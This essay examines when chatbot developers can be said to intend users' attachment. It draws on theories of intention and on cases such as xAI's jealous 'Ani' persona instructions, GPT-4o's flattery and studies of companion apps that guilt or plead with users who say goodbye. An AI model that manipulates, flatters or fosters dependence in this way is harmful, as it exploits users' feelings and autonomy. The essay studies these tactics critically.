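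Users can feel distress even while a chatbot is still available. People who are attached to something miss it when they are away from it, and missing it may be what brings them back. If a developer relies on this, its plan needs users to miss the chatbot, so that feeling is not a side effect under even the strictest account of intention. On the strict view, then, it is easier to excuse a developer for the grief of users who lost GPT-4o than for a notification written to make someone miss the chatbot.

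### What Quinn condemns and the strict view excuses

Suppose a developer uses attachment to bring people back and then retires the model. The company gains nothing from their grief and would much prefer them to move cheerfully to the new version. On the strict view, that is enough to make the grief a side effect. On Quinn's version, the grief is not a mere side effect, whether or not the company wanted people to suffer, because the company deliberately engaged their affection to bring them back and they were harmed through that affection. It treated their capacity to become fond of something as a resource for its own use.

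Many people will find this the more natural complaint. Users who feel exploited say that a company played on their feelings, and rarely accuse it of wanting them to be miserable.

The objection by Fischer and colleagues is weaker here than it is against Quinn's theory as a whole. Suppose a user goes back to her chatbot out of fondness, runs down her phone's battery and misses an urgent call. On the wide reading of Quinn, the developer is a direct agent of that harm, which is as absurd as blaming Jack for the drunk driver. The narrower reading excludes this case, because her fondness was useful to the company and the flat battery was not. But it does not obviously exclude the grief, which comes from the company breaking the same bond that brought her back. A defender could reply that the bond's usefulness in bringing her back and the harm of losing it are different aspects of the bond, but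 this repeats the bomber's argument and seems no more convincing here.

Quinn's requirement that the action violate a right is harder to meet. Someone who signs up for a companion app, knowing what it is and how the company makes money, may not be able to complain that her rights were violated if she becomes attached. A student who wanted help with her homework and came to believe that the chatbot cared about her, because it led her to think so, has a better claim that the company deceived her.

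The requirement also means that Quinn's version sometimes excuses what the strict view condemns. Suppose a company offers an ordinary, honestly described chatbot, hoping that a few lonely people will come to depend on it and pay for years. Like the man who sends his uncle out into the storm, the company violates no one's rights. But it is counting on these people's dependence, so on the strict view it intends that dependence.

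## When a training process finds the means and many people decide

A team that starts a training run often doesn't know how training will raise the ratings. The team wants whatever raises them, and the chatbot becomes warmer because warmth does, though nobody at the company chose warmth. The people who notice this afterwards may not be the ones who chose to train on ratings or who approve the release. So even if we know how much of the approval comes through users' feelings, we may not be able to say that anyone planned it that way.

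### Wanting whatever works

Suppose a sales manager tells her staff to raise sales by 10%, using any lawful method. They succeed, and she later learns that they did it mostly by phoning lonely customers and befriending them. She intended her staff to find some way to raise sales. It is much less clear that she intended the friendships, which she had never thought of.

Most plans have gaps of this kind. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston. He needs to buy a ticket, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house, because he trusts himself to settle it in time. Similarly, the manager trusts her staff to fill the gaps in her plan, and the developer trusts a training run to do so.

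Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, distinguishes two ways of leaving a choice open. Someone who wants a cookie from a tray of two, and doesn't care which, intends only to get one or the other. Any mechanism that moves his hand to one of them will do. The second case is a traveller who intends to go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria. The two events clash, and he cares which one he attends, so he keeps both trips possible until he learns which is better. Then he drops the other and continues to carry out the same intention, now settled on one trip.

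A developer may be like the person with the cookies. If it has thought of clearer answers, a warmer tone and flattery as ways to raise ratings, and is content with any of them, it has accepted warmth in advance without intending it in particular. It can't then say that warmth had nothing to do with its plan. The person who sent a hired killer to shoot the first mammal the killer saw would have a similar problem if that person had considered that the mammal might be a zookeeper.

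A developer that never thought of warmth has a better defence. Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, holds that something is a person's means only if she sees it as a method that serves her purpose. If Riley tells a joke on the phone and someone else in the room happens to laugh, the joke caused the laughter but was not Riley's means of causing it. Likewise, the developer's means was only the training run, not the warmth.

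Still, people sometimes leave the method open because they would rather not name it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people one cent per point reported on ten private die rolls, so anyone could earn more through false reports. About 95% of those who made the reports themselves were honest. The others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% of them stayed honest when they had to tell it which number to report for each roll, but only about 15% did when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so whichever kind of instruction they could give. This suggests that they weren't looking for a deniable way to cheat, even though most people cheated when given the dial.

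The dial is an unusually clear case because profit could rise only through false reports, so anyone who thought about it knew they were asking for them. Ratings can rise for many reasons, including better answers, so a developer can ask for higher ratings without suspecting that warmth will produce them. That lack of suspicion is harder to believe in a second run, after the team has seen what the first one did.

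Sales staff also differ from a training run because they can object. In a later experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people acting for someone else often refused instructions to cheat on every roll, though they stood to earn more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all fairly old models now, complied 98% of the time. These were finished models following written instructions, which is different from training. But a training run has no employee who might object to befriending lonely people, so the developer has more reason than the sales manager to check how the run got its result.

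### One product, three decisions

In the earlier example, a developer's plain chatbot had 60% approval and its warm version had 70%, but the warm version made extra mistakes, which the developer counted as a loss of 3 points. This time, a training run produced the warm version, and nobody expected it to be warm.

When the developer starts the training run, it has no belief about users' warm feelings that could guide its choice. It therefore does not intend those feelings, though it may have been careless.

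Before release, the developer tests the new version and finds that 9 of the 10 extra points come through warm feelings. If it releases the warm version anyway, it intends those feelings by the substitution test, as before. The chatbot hasn't changed, but the developer now knows how its plan works. The developer is carrying out its old intention in a definite form, like Ferrero's traveller once he has settled on Italy. The same would be true of the sales manager if she learned about the friendships in June and then set a higher target for the autumn, counting on her staff to reach it in the same way.

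The developer might rightly object that keeping a product despite an effect is not keeping it for the effect. This is easy to forget when reading the minutes of a release meeting, because someone who seriously considers a side effect and goes ahead seems to have decided on the whole package. If deciding on something meant intending it, people would intend every side effect they had carefully considered before going ahead. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, agrees with Bratman that we should reject the step from deciding to intending. So minutes that mention growing attachment and end with the word "approved" show that the company accepted the attachment, but not that the company wanted it.

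But the objection helps the developer only if something else was enough to justify the release. Nothing else was enough here, because 9 points came through warm feelings. If the tests had traced only 1 point to those feelings, the developer could truthfully say that it released the warm version for other reasons, as OpenAI apparently could when it went back to a flattering version of GPT-4o that was better at mathematics.

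Now the company adopts a rule against releasing any new version with lower approval than the current one. Its engineers produce a cooler version that keeps the clearer wording and fixes the mistakes, but loses the 1 point of approval that came through warm feelings. Fixing the mistakes doesn't raise approval, because users rarely notice them. By the company's own valuation, the cooler version is worth 69 and the warm one 67, so it should want to switch. The rule blocks the switch because the cooler version's approval is 69%, compared with 70% for the warm one.

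Only that single point now keeps the warm version in use. If the cooler version were certain to produce the same feelings, it would score 70% and the company would release it. So a side effect of the original release has become something the company relies on. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* describes an intended effect as one whose absence makes an action at least partly a failure. Under this rule, a version that leaves users feeling less warmth fails even if it is better in every other way.

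The company may reply that the rule was only a check on quality. As with a retention rule, what the company does when the rule blocks something like the cooler version is better evidence than this reply. If managers see why that version failed and approve it anyway, they are treating the score as a check. If they see why and still uphold the block, they are probably protecting the point in the score that comes from feelings, although they may also be protecting the rule, since one exception can lead to others.

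The rule also makes it harder for the company to show that it is keeping the product despite users' attachment. Liao reports Kamm's argument about a version of the trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the people in danger, and only the body of a man standing on it would stop the trolley. Kamm thinks someone could divert the trolley because it will hit the man and then try to push him out of the way, which would make no sense if she intended him to be hit. A company could likewise release a warm chatbot, then add features that weaken users' attachment, such as suggestions to call a friend, and accept lower approval if they work. Under the rule, such a feature could fail the check because weakening attachment lowered approval.

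Liao doubts that such efforts excuse much. He imagines inviting a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant, which he would not do unless he expected the friend to pay. He resolves to take the bill when it comes, drop no hints and refuse the friend's first offer, but he thinks he would still be treating the friend as a "walking check book". A company does much the same when it expects attached users to cover its costs and shows them break reminders that it expects them to ignore.

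*Rethinking the Party Case* (2019) argues that whether it is permissible to usefully involve people depends on their independent rights, not on whether anyone intends to involve them. If so, whether the company had misled users about what the chatbot was, for example, matters more than whether it had come to rely on their feelings.

### When no one holds the whole plan

In a large company, no single person may have both the knowledge and the authority that the developer has in this example. Suppose one team picks thumbs-up ratings because there are plenty of them. Another team interviews users and finds that those who have become attached give more thumbs-up ratings. The executives see a chart of rising ratings and approve the release. Together, these people have the knowledge and authority to plan to profit from attachment, but none of them has formed that plan.

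Bratman explains how people can share an intention without supposing that they have a group mind. On his account, it is enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, so neither plans to throw the other into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
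4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only if the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

People can share an intention even if they have different reasons for it. So the people in this company may well share an intention to release a chatbot that users like, even if some want to help users and others want a bonus. But they don't share an intention to profit from attachment, because the executives and the team that chose the ratings know nothing about it. This would change if that team began using the interviews to decide which reactions to train on, the executives backed the idea, and everyone understood what they were doing.

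This doesn't clear the company, because Bratman's conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, and he allows that people might share one in other ways. He also developed the account for small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor, which is more like a company. He also accepts that someone who controls how another person acts can intend that person's action. An executive who directs both teams could therefore intend on her own that they produce attachment, whatever the teams think they are doing.

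The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents in their own right. According to List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, a group agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of what it represents. To be responsible for what it does, it must also be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgment, be free to choose, and have the information it needs or at least reasonable access to it. List thinks a suitably organized company can meet all these conditions.

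He uses a court of three judges to show how a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. The same could happen on a release committee. Suppose its three members agree that they should keep a version for the sake of attachment only if three conditions hold: attachment brings users back, return visits should decide releases, and the attachment does users no harm.

| | Does attachment bring users back? | Should return visits decide releases? | Is the attachment harmless? | Keep the version for this reason? |
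|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members would vote against keeping the version on these grounds. But if the committee votes on each question separately and acts on the answers, it keeps the version. Few committees vote this way, but companies often let a different team settle each question and then treat the answers as fixed. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* says that groups can believe and decide things that no member does, and takes this as strong evidence that group agents exist.

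On List's approach, a company could rely on attachment even if nobody in it endorsed the whole plan, but its decision process would have to combine the parts of that plan. The company with the interviews did not intend the attachment, because the findings stayed with the staff who made them and the executives relied on the chart. It is still answerable for overlooking the attachment, since it had easy access to its own staff's findings. If its release procedure had instead favoured versions that scored higher on the interviewers' estimate of attachment, the company would have intended the attachment, even if each employee had only filled in one box on a form.

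Some philosophers think that arguments like List's show at most that small groups within a corporation, such as the committee, are agents. The blame would then fall on those groups and on individuals. Whether or not they are right, List thinks individuals can also be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, authorizing it, or designing the organization that made it. Responsibility for the design is easy to miss, but someone arranged for the executives to see a chart of approval and not the interviews, or never considered whether they should see both.

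### Choosing not to find out

An executive may also prefer not to see the interviews. He might suspect that some users are becoming dependent but cancel a study of them because a bad result would delay the release. Treating him as having foreseen what he suspected would settle only part of the question, because philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for not knowing something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* discusses a man who presses a button that starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. On a common view, he is to blame for her fall only if he knew that pressing the button would cause it, or if his ignorance was his own fault. Similarly, an executive may know that he is approving a better-liked chatbot but not that it makes lonely people dependent. On this view, whether he is to blame for their dependence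 depends largely on why he doesn't know.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. Volitionists hold that they are to blame only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. Attributionists hold that they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Either view can justify blaming the executive who cancels the study, assuming he knew he ought to let it go ahead. Only attributionists would blame an executive who never thought of ordering one because users' feelings didn't matter to him. Volitionists would judge him less harshly than a colleague who worried about those feelings but chose not to find out, which seems backwards. Attributionism avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because an outsider may be unable to tell a lack of concern from overwork.

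Many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as seriously as knowledge. Some philosophers accept this only in certain cases, for example when the person's motives are as bad as those of someone who knew. On this view, an executive who cancels the study to protect his bonus is worse than one who cancels it because he thinks the interviews would invade users' privacy. An executive who would have released the chatbot whatever the study found also cared no more about users than one who knew and released it anyway.

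People can count on something they only suspect, though deliberate ignorance itself isn't intention. A terror bomber who isn't sure whether anyone is in the building still intends to kill whoever is there. If the executive suspects that the company is growing because users depend on it, and cancels the study because a clear result would force him to remove what brings them back, he is counting on their dependence. If he cancels it because it costs too much, he isn't counting on their dependence, though he may still be to blame.

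### Mistakes in judging a company

Suppose an engineer writes in a group chat that the new version will make people fall in love with it. The message shows what he hoped, or perhaps only what he found funny. It is evidence of the company's intention if he had the authority to choose the version, or if those with that authority acted for the same reason. Without other evidence that one of these conditions was met, the message supports a case against the engineer rather than the company. A similar remark from a chief executive is stronger evidence, though chief executives also say things that nobody acts on.

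People also make the opposite mistake of excusing a company because no individual knew everything. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very bad safety standards, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The excuse is too broad, because any organization large enough to have departments could use it. With a chatbot, one can ask whether the company would have seen the problem if one team had sent its findings to another.

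Each team may add that the release would have gone ahead without its contribution. But every voter can say the same when a motion passes by several votes, and it would be strange if nobody were responsible. List mentions a better test, which is whether someone's contribution was a necessary part of some set of contributions that was enough to produce the result. A voter on the winning side passes this test even if the motion would have passed without her.

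Someone who studies a company from outside may be the first to put all these facts together. They can show that the company should have foreseen users' attachment, but they would be wrong to assume it had a plan if nobody there had worked one out and its procedures never carried one out.

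## Instructions that give a chatbot a persona

A company that writes a persona instruction must put into words what the chatbot should do. Anyone who obtains the text can then read part of the company's plan instead of inferring it from release decisions.

The text can still mislead. Someone may have copied it from an older product, it may have little effect on the model, or its author may not be the company that trained the model. OpenAI sells access to its models to other businesses, which write their own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, gives those instructions priority over the user's but not over OpenAI's fixed rules. In it, OpenAI also says it aims to allow these businesses "broad latitude". If a business tells one of these models to play a devoted girlfriend, the instruction is evidence of what that business wanted. OpenAI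 may only have foreseen that some customers would write such instructions.

### Four instructions

These four invented instructions say progressively more about what a developer intends:

1. Be friendly and clear.
2. Match the user's mood.
3. You are in love with the user.
4. Make the user feel they cannot do without you.

The instruction "Be friendly and clear" describes only the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot can comply even if the user feels nothing. The developer presumably expects users to find such replies pleasant, but we can't infer much more about feelings, since any shop might give its staff the same instruction. If some users become attached, the instruction isn't evidence that the developer wanted that, although a rule about retaining users or an internal memo might be.

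The instruction "Match the user's mood" tells the chatbot to respond to an emotion the user already has. The developer might want the conversation to feel natural or people to feel understood. Only the second aim concerns users' feelings, and it falls well short of wanting users to become attached. The instruction is better evidence of what a competent developer should have foreseen than of what the developer intended. A chatbot that matches the mood of someone furious with her sister may well make her angrier.

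The instruction "You are in love with the user" gives the character an emotion but doesn't specify what the user should feel. Its meaning depends on the product.

A chatbot can't follow the last instruction unless the user comes to feel dependent, so a developer who gives it seriously intends that feeling, even on the strict view of intention. The instruction doesn't show why the developer wants this. Money is the obvious reason, but a clinic might want patients coming off heroin to rely heavily on its chatbot for a few weeks. It also matters whether the author is serious, since a safety researcher might write the same sentence to test whether a model refuses, and be pleased if it did.

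### The character's emotion and the user's

A game designer who tells a chatbot to play a villain who hates the player does not want the player to hate anyone. A character may also be in love with the user because the plot of a story they are writing together requires it. One can test whether a character's emotion is aimed at the user by asking whether it would still serve a purpose if the user felt nothing. The love in the story would still serve the plot. But when a companion app tells a lonely man that his companion loves him, the line achieves nothing if he feels nothing, so giving the character that emotion is a way of producing one in him.

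The substitution test gives the same result. If the man were guaranteed to feel loved anyway, the company would not need the character's love, but the couple writing the story still would.

In a companion app, the instruction "you are in love with the user" shows that the developer intended users to feel loved, but not whether it intended them to form a lasting attachment. People enjoy love scenes in films without becoming attached to the actors, and a company might similarly want its users to feel loved just for an evening.

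In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour and policy wrote that giving an assistant romantic interests, a fictional backstory or a fear of death "would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion". Anyone who believes this and writes a romantic persona anyway has at least foreseen the dependence, though other companies may not share this belief.

### xAI's companions

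xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began to release animated companions in its Grok app in July 2025. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026), quote instructions from source code that the *Washington Post* obtained and verified. xAI told Ani, a romantic character, that she was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "possessive of the user", and that she expected the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Its instructions for other companions included creating a connection that "leaves them breathless and wanting more right now", and putting in a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

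Jealousy is an emotion for the character, and some users may enjoy it as drama, but a companion shows it mainly when the user pays attention to someone else or tries to step back. A user called Carlos described this to the *New York Times* (Conger, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, 2025). He told Ani that he was married and no longer wanted their conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he said. She swore at him and expressed jealousy, much as xAI had instructed.

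The demand for adoration is also part of the character, but a user who plays along has to supply the adoration, or at least pretend to. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that xAI's instructions also called Ani "codependent", which is hard to be without another person. A version of her instructions posted on X on launch day, whose authenticity is less certain, comes closest to the third invented example. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, it made her the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend".

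Only the line about leaving people breathless plainly names a state the user should be in. It is the closest these texts come to telling a chatbot to make itself indispensable, though "right now" suggests an immediate appetite for more conversation rather than a lasting bond. Some other lines call for engagement without naming an emotion. For example, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes xAI's instructions for a conspiracy theorist persona to "keep the human engaged" with follow-up questions.

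Together with the instructions, other evidence about xAI looks like a plan to use emotion to keep people talking. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had championed a new measure in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Conger reports that users earn points for having long conversations with the companions and for sharing their hopes and dreams, and unlock more explicit content as they progress through levels. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) describes "streaks" that unlock special clothing, and push notifications that continue sexual scenes.

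Musk has given a different purpose, saying that the companions would strengthen people's real-world connections and even raise the birth rate. A possessive girlfriend seems poorly suited to that purpose. xAI did not respond to either newspaper's questions, and neither article establishes who wrote the lines. Their authorship matters less than it would for a remark in a group chat, because xAI put them into its product. Some of its employees also share a private chat with Ani's users, so they could easily have learned how people feel about her.

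### ChatGPT's instructions before and after the rollback

OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT in April 2025 were much milder. The blogger Willison (2025) compared the versions from before and after the company's first attempt to stop GPT-4o flattering people, using copies extracted from the chatbot. The earlier version instructed ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe" and show "genuine curiosity", with the stated aim of making the conversation feel natural. This is close to the second invented instruction. The curiosity is an attitude for the character, and its main point is presumably to make people feel that someone is listening.

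Willison at first thought this text caused the flattery. OpenAI later said that the phrase about the user's vibe was not to blame, and other observers reported that it had been there much longer. A persona instruction can therefore show what a developer asked for without explaining what the chatbot did.

In the replacement, OpenAI told the chatbot to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI still asked for warmth but ruled out such flattery as a way of winning approval. Like the company's other statements against flattery, this change is little evidence of whether it wanted people to feel close to ChatGPT.

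OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in her post that the company was aiming for a chatbot that is warm and considerate "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". She also thought that how alive a model seems depends a lot on the examples and tone the company reinforces in training. So OpenAI regarded users' impressions of ChatGPT as at least partly within its control.

### Rules against dependence

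OpenAI has since made its rules more explicit. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it updated the *Model Spec* to make clear that its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds a commitment to encourage teenagers' offline relationships. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room to pursue time on site that the company thinks is good for people.

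Suppose a company writes rules like these but keeps training its chatbot on ratings, and attached users give higher ratings. The company is like a pub landlord who puts up a notice telling staff not to serve drunk customers, but pays staff for each drink they sell. If he thinks nearly all his revenue comes from sober customers, the notice may be sincere and the pay scheme merely careless. If he knows that drunk customers bring in half his revenue, and he has signed a lease he can't afford without their money, he is relying on what he forbids. Since the notice is the same in both cases, what he does when staff obey it and revenue falls is better evidence of his intent.

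A rule against dependence at least shows that the company has thought about dependence, so it can no longer say that the problem never occurred to anyone.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the rules in its *Model Spec*, so one part of the training may discourage what another part rewards. OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and such a gap can exist without bad faith. The company has also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. A company that wanted people to become dependent would have little reason to make such a test difficult, except for show. The test would be even stronger evidence if a bad result could stop the release of a model that users liked.

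None of this conflicts with the earlier evidence that OpenAI wanted users to feel some connection with ChatGPT. A company can want that without wanting users to become too attached, but it has to keep checking whether they have.

### What current models do by default

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check whether chatbots follow rules of this kind. They first drew up a code of conduct. More than 30 psychologists contributed, as did safety staff at AI companies and attorneys in court cases about young people who had come to serious harm. The code's three principles are that chatbots should be open about not being human, should protect people's relationships with one another, and should not prolong conversations at the user's expense. These lead to more specific requirements, for example that a chatbot should not invent a personal life, claim emotions, flatter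 people or offer itself as a replacement for human company.

Each requirement is a default that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for role-play. By this standard, a developer could tell a chatbot to be in love with users who asked for a romance, but not with users who wanted help with homework.

To test the models, Huang and colleagues collected 969 opening messages. Real people had sent about a third of them to ChatGPT, and AI models adapted the rest from real messages. For each message, they noted which requirements older models had broken in their replies, which gave them 3,147 requirements to check. They then had newer models answer the same messages and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the replies.

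Grok-4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, broke the code in 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate of the 26 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke it in 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba broke it in around 60%. These rates are higher than in everyday use because each check is one that an older model had failed. The rates rose in longer conversations, to 20.1% for Grok-4.7 and 24.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Huang and colleagues have kept those conversations private, so developers could not have trained on them.

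Across all the models, the two most common failures were offering distressed users comfort or companionship in place of other people, and not correcting users who seemed to think the chatbot was a person. Each occurred in 63% of the relevant checks. Some people would call comforting a distressed person kind, and Huang and colleagues say that a violation indicates a behaviour linked to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

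xAI's models went from breaking the code in 67.3% of checks to 13.8% in nineteen months, so a developer can evidently reduce such behaviour a great deal. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that a capable chatbot is bound to seem intimate because it learned from human conversation. The scores don't measure what any developer intended, however. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before answering made almost no difference, which suggests that training is the way to reduce the behaviour.

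xAI wrote Ani's instructions and also has the lowest score. These facts are compatible because the test covers ordinary chatbots, not companions. If xAI gave Grok-4.7 a jealous girlfriend persona today, most of the jealousy would have to come from the instructions. That inference is weaker for Ani's launch in 2025, when xAI's models were much more likely to become intimate without being asked.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

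Outsiders can usually see what a companion app's chatbot says, but not the instructions the company gave it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They chose this moment because users often say goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

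Researchers tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people checked each reply to the farewell for emotional manipulation. They found it in 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had none.

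De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

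| Reply to the farewell | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protesting at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

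All five replies kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. The hint made people curious, and several of the other replies made them write back in anger. Many people were being polite. One person, whose chatbot companion had just role-played grabbing their arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

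The experiment measured about an extra minute after a single conversation, which is far from attachment. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the chatbot. The effect of repeated pleading on someone who already has such a bond is still unknown.

It is also unclear whether the companies meant their companions to behave like this. De Freitas and colleagues call the replies "tactics" and note that the apps make money from engagement. They treat Flourish as evidence that a company's design aims matter, but it is one app and differs from the others in many ways. They leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers know how common the replies are.

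The results give some reason to doubt that the manipulation was deliberately planned. A company that had carefully designed its farewells to keep people would have used the hint, which held them longest and annoyed them least. Yet such hints appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while complaints about leaving too soon appeared in 34% and suggestions that leaving would hurt the companion in 21%. This looks more like a chatbot imitating clingy people than a well-tested product, although a company may have wanted people to stay and never tested what worked.

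Sometimes a user, not the company, writes the persona. Character.ai advertises characters that its users create, and a user may have wanted a clingy boyfriend. Replika can't attribute its persona to users as easily, since it offers a single companion of its own. But a company that has read the study and changes nothing can no longer say that it did not know. If it removes the pleading, sees conversations get shorter and puts the pleading back, it is using the emotion as a means to prolong conversations.

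### Companions for adults who ask for one

Some companies openly offer the emotional attachment that others deny seeking. Replika's maker advertises it as "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi AI lets people design romantic partners. When an adult signs up for a companion to love, it would be pointless for the company to call that love a side effect. The company intends it, much as a romantic novelist intends readers to cry, and the dispute is about whether that is wrong.

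Alex Cardinell, who founded Nomi AI, told the *New York Times* that many of its users are divorced or widowed, and that a chatbot can be a safer way to explore desire than meeting someone in person. Vivian, a woman who talks to xAI's character Valentine every day, said she had become happier and gone back to writing poetry. A reader commenting on the post by OpenAI's head of model behaviour objected that people like her "aren't confused about the nature of these relationships". If these users are right about themselves, the principle of double effect may not apply, since it covers only cases where there is a harm.

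But a user who asks for a companion that loves him has not agreed to everything a company might have it do. Carlos chose to talk to Ani, but he later regretted the sexual conversations, and when he asked for something less intimate, Ani acted jealous. Wanting a companion to be in love with you is also different from wanting it to make leaving difficult, even if some users would ask for that too. Cardinell says that people can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app". His app was not among the six in the study of farewells, but on five of those, the companion often pushed back just as the user was about to leave. A company can much more credibly claim that users have chosen to stay if its companions let people go at the first goodbye.

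The offer must also reach only adults. xAI asks users for a birth year that makes them over 18, but Common Sense Media found that after prolonged use, companions built for teenagers could start replying to teen accounts with adult companions' voices and explicit content.

Even an adult's request counts for less as permission once a bond has formed. Someone who chooses a romantic companion on the first day can easily do without it, but after six months they may keep it partly to avoid the distress of losing it. The company can't treat that later choice as new permission for the attachment that led to it.

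## Whether the emotion is a harm and whether the benefits justify it

Some people say a chatbot companion has made them happier, and others say they can't stop talking to one. Both groups may be attached in the same sense, so we can't tell whether attachment harmed anyone just from knowing that a developer produced it. It is even less obvious what the harm would be with gratitude, which is usually pleasant to feel.

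### Thanking a chatbot

An emotion can be mistaken without doing any harm. Fear fits only what is dangerous, so someone who is afraid of a harmless spider is making a mistake, but the fear may do no more than make her walk around it. On the usual view, gratitude to someone fits only if they acted out of goodwill. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, argue that an AI assistant can simulate caring for its user but can't truly care, if caring involves a feeling of concern. They take no side on whether AI systems could be conscious and discuss only systems that are not. If today's chatbots are not conscious, anyone grateful to one for its kindness has made a mistake.

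Most thanks probably involve no such mistake. Kirk and colleagues point out that people have been polite to computers for decades, and someone who types "thanks" out of habit has no false belief about what she is thanking.

Suppose a widower thanks his chatbot every night and believes that it is glad to help him. If the belief changes nothing else in his life, it seems fairly harmless, though he might be hurt to discover the truth, as people are when they learn that a friend was paid to visit. The greater danger is that gratitude gives people a reason to do something in return. He may feel indebted to the chatbot, even though it can't be owed anything, and keep paying the company for a subscription he can't afford. He may also follow bad advice because doubting it would feel disloyal.

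Perhaps users owe their thanks to the people who made the chatbot, since they at least are capable of goodwill. An engineer who fought for months to make it respond well to suicidal users seems to deserve some. But customers don't usually owe a company gratitude for what they have paid for, and kindness that a company produces to win users' approval is hardly goodwill. So the more a developer's plan relied on users' gratitude, the less gratitude the developer deserves. A developer that was trying to help people, and merely expected some of them to be grateful, deserves more.

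The main trials of chatbots' emotional effects have measured attachment, loneliness and trust rather than gratitude, so they are little help in judging how often misplaced gratitude leads to harm. There is much more evidence about attachment.

### What can be bad about attachment

Manzini and colleagues describe a spectrum of attachment to AI assistants. At the harmless end, it is like a child's attachment to a toy. At the other end is emotional dependence, in which people find it difficult or impossible to part with the technology and become less able to make free and informed decisions. Manzini and colleagues judge relationships with assistants by four values taken from relationships between people: benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care.

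Comfort is a benefit, whether or not its source cares about the person. When a man who can't sleep feels calmer after ten minutes with a chatbot, that comfort is a problem mainly if it keeps him from dealing with whatever is keeping him awake.

Dependence threatens a user's autonomy even if she is content. A user who can't bear to lose her chatbot would find it hard to refuse a higher price or a request for private information. Manzini and colleagues observe that she may come to depend on it "without any intention on the part of the assistant or their developers". They recommend that developers never design an assistant to create dependence and that developers also explore ways to test for unintended dependence.

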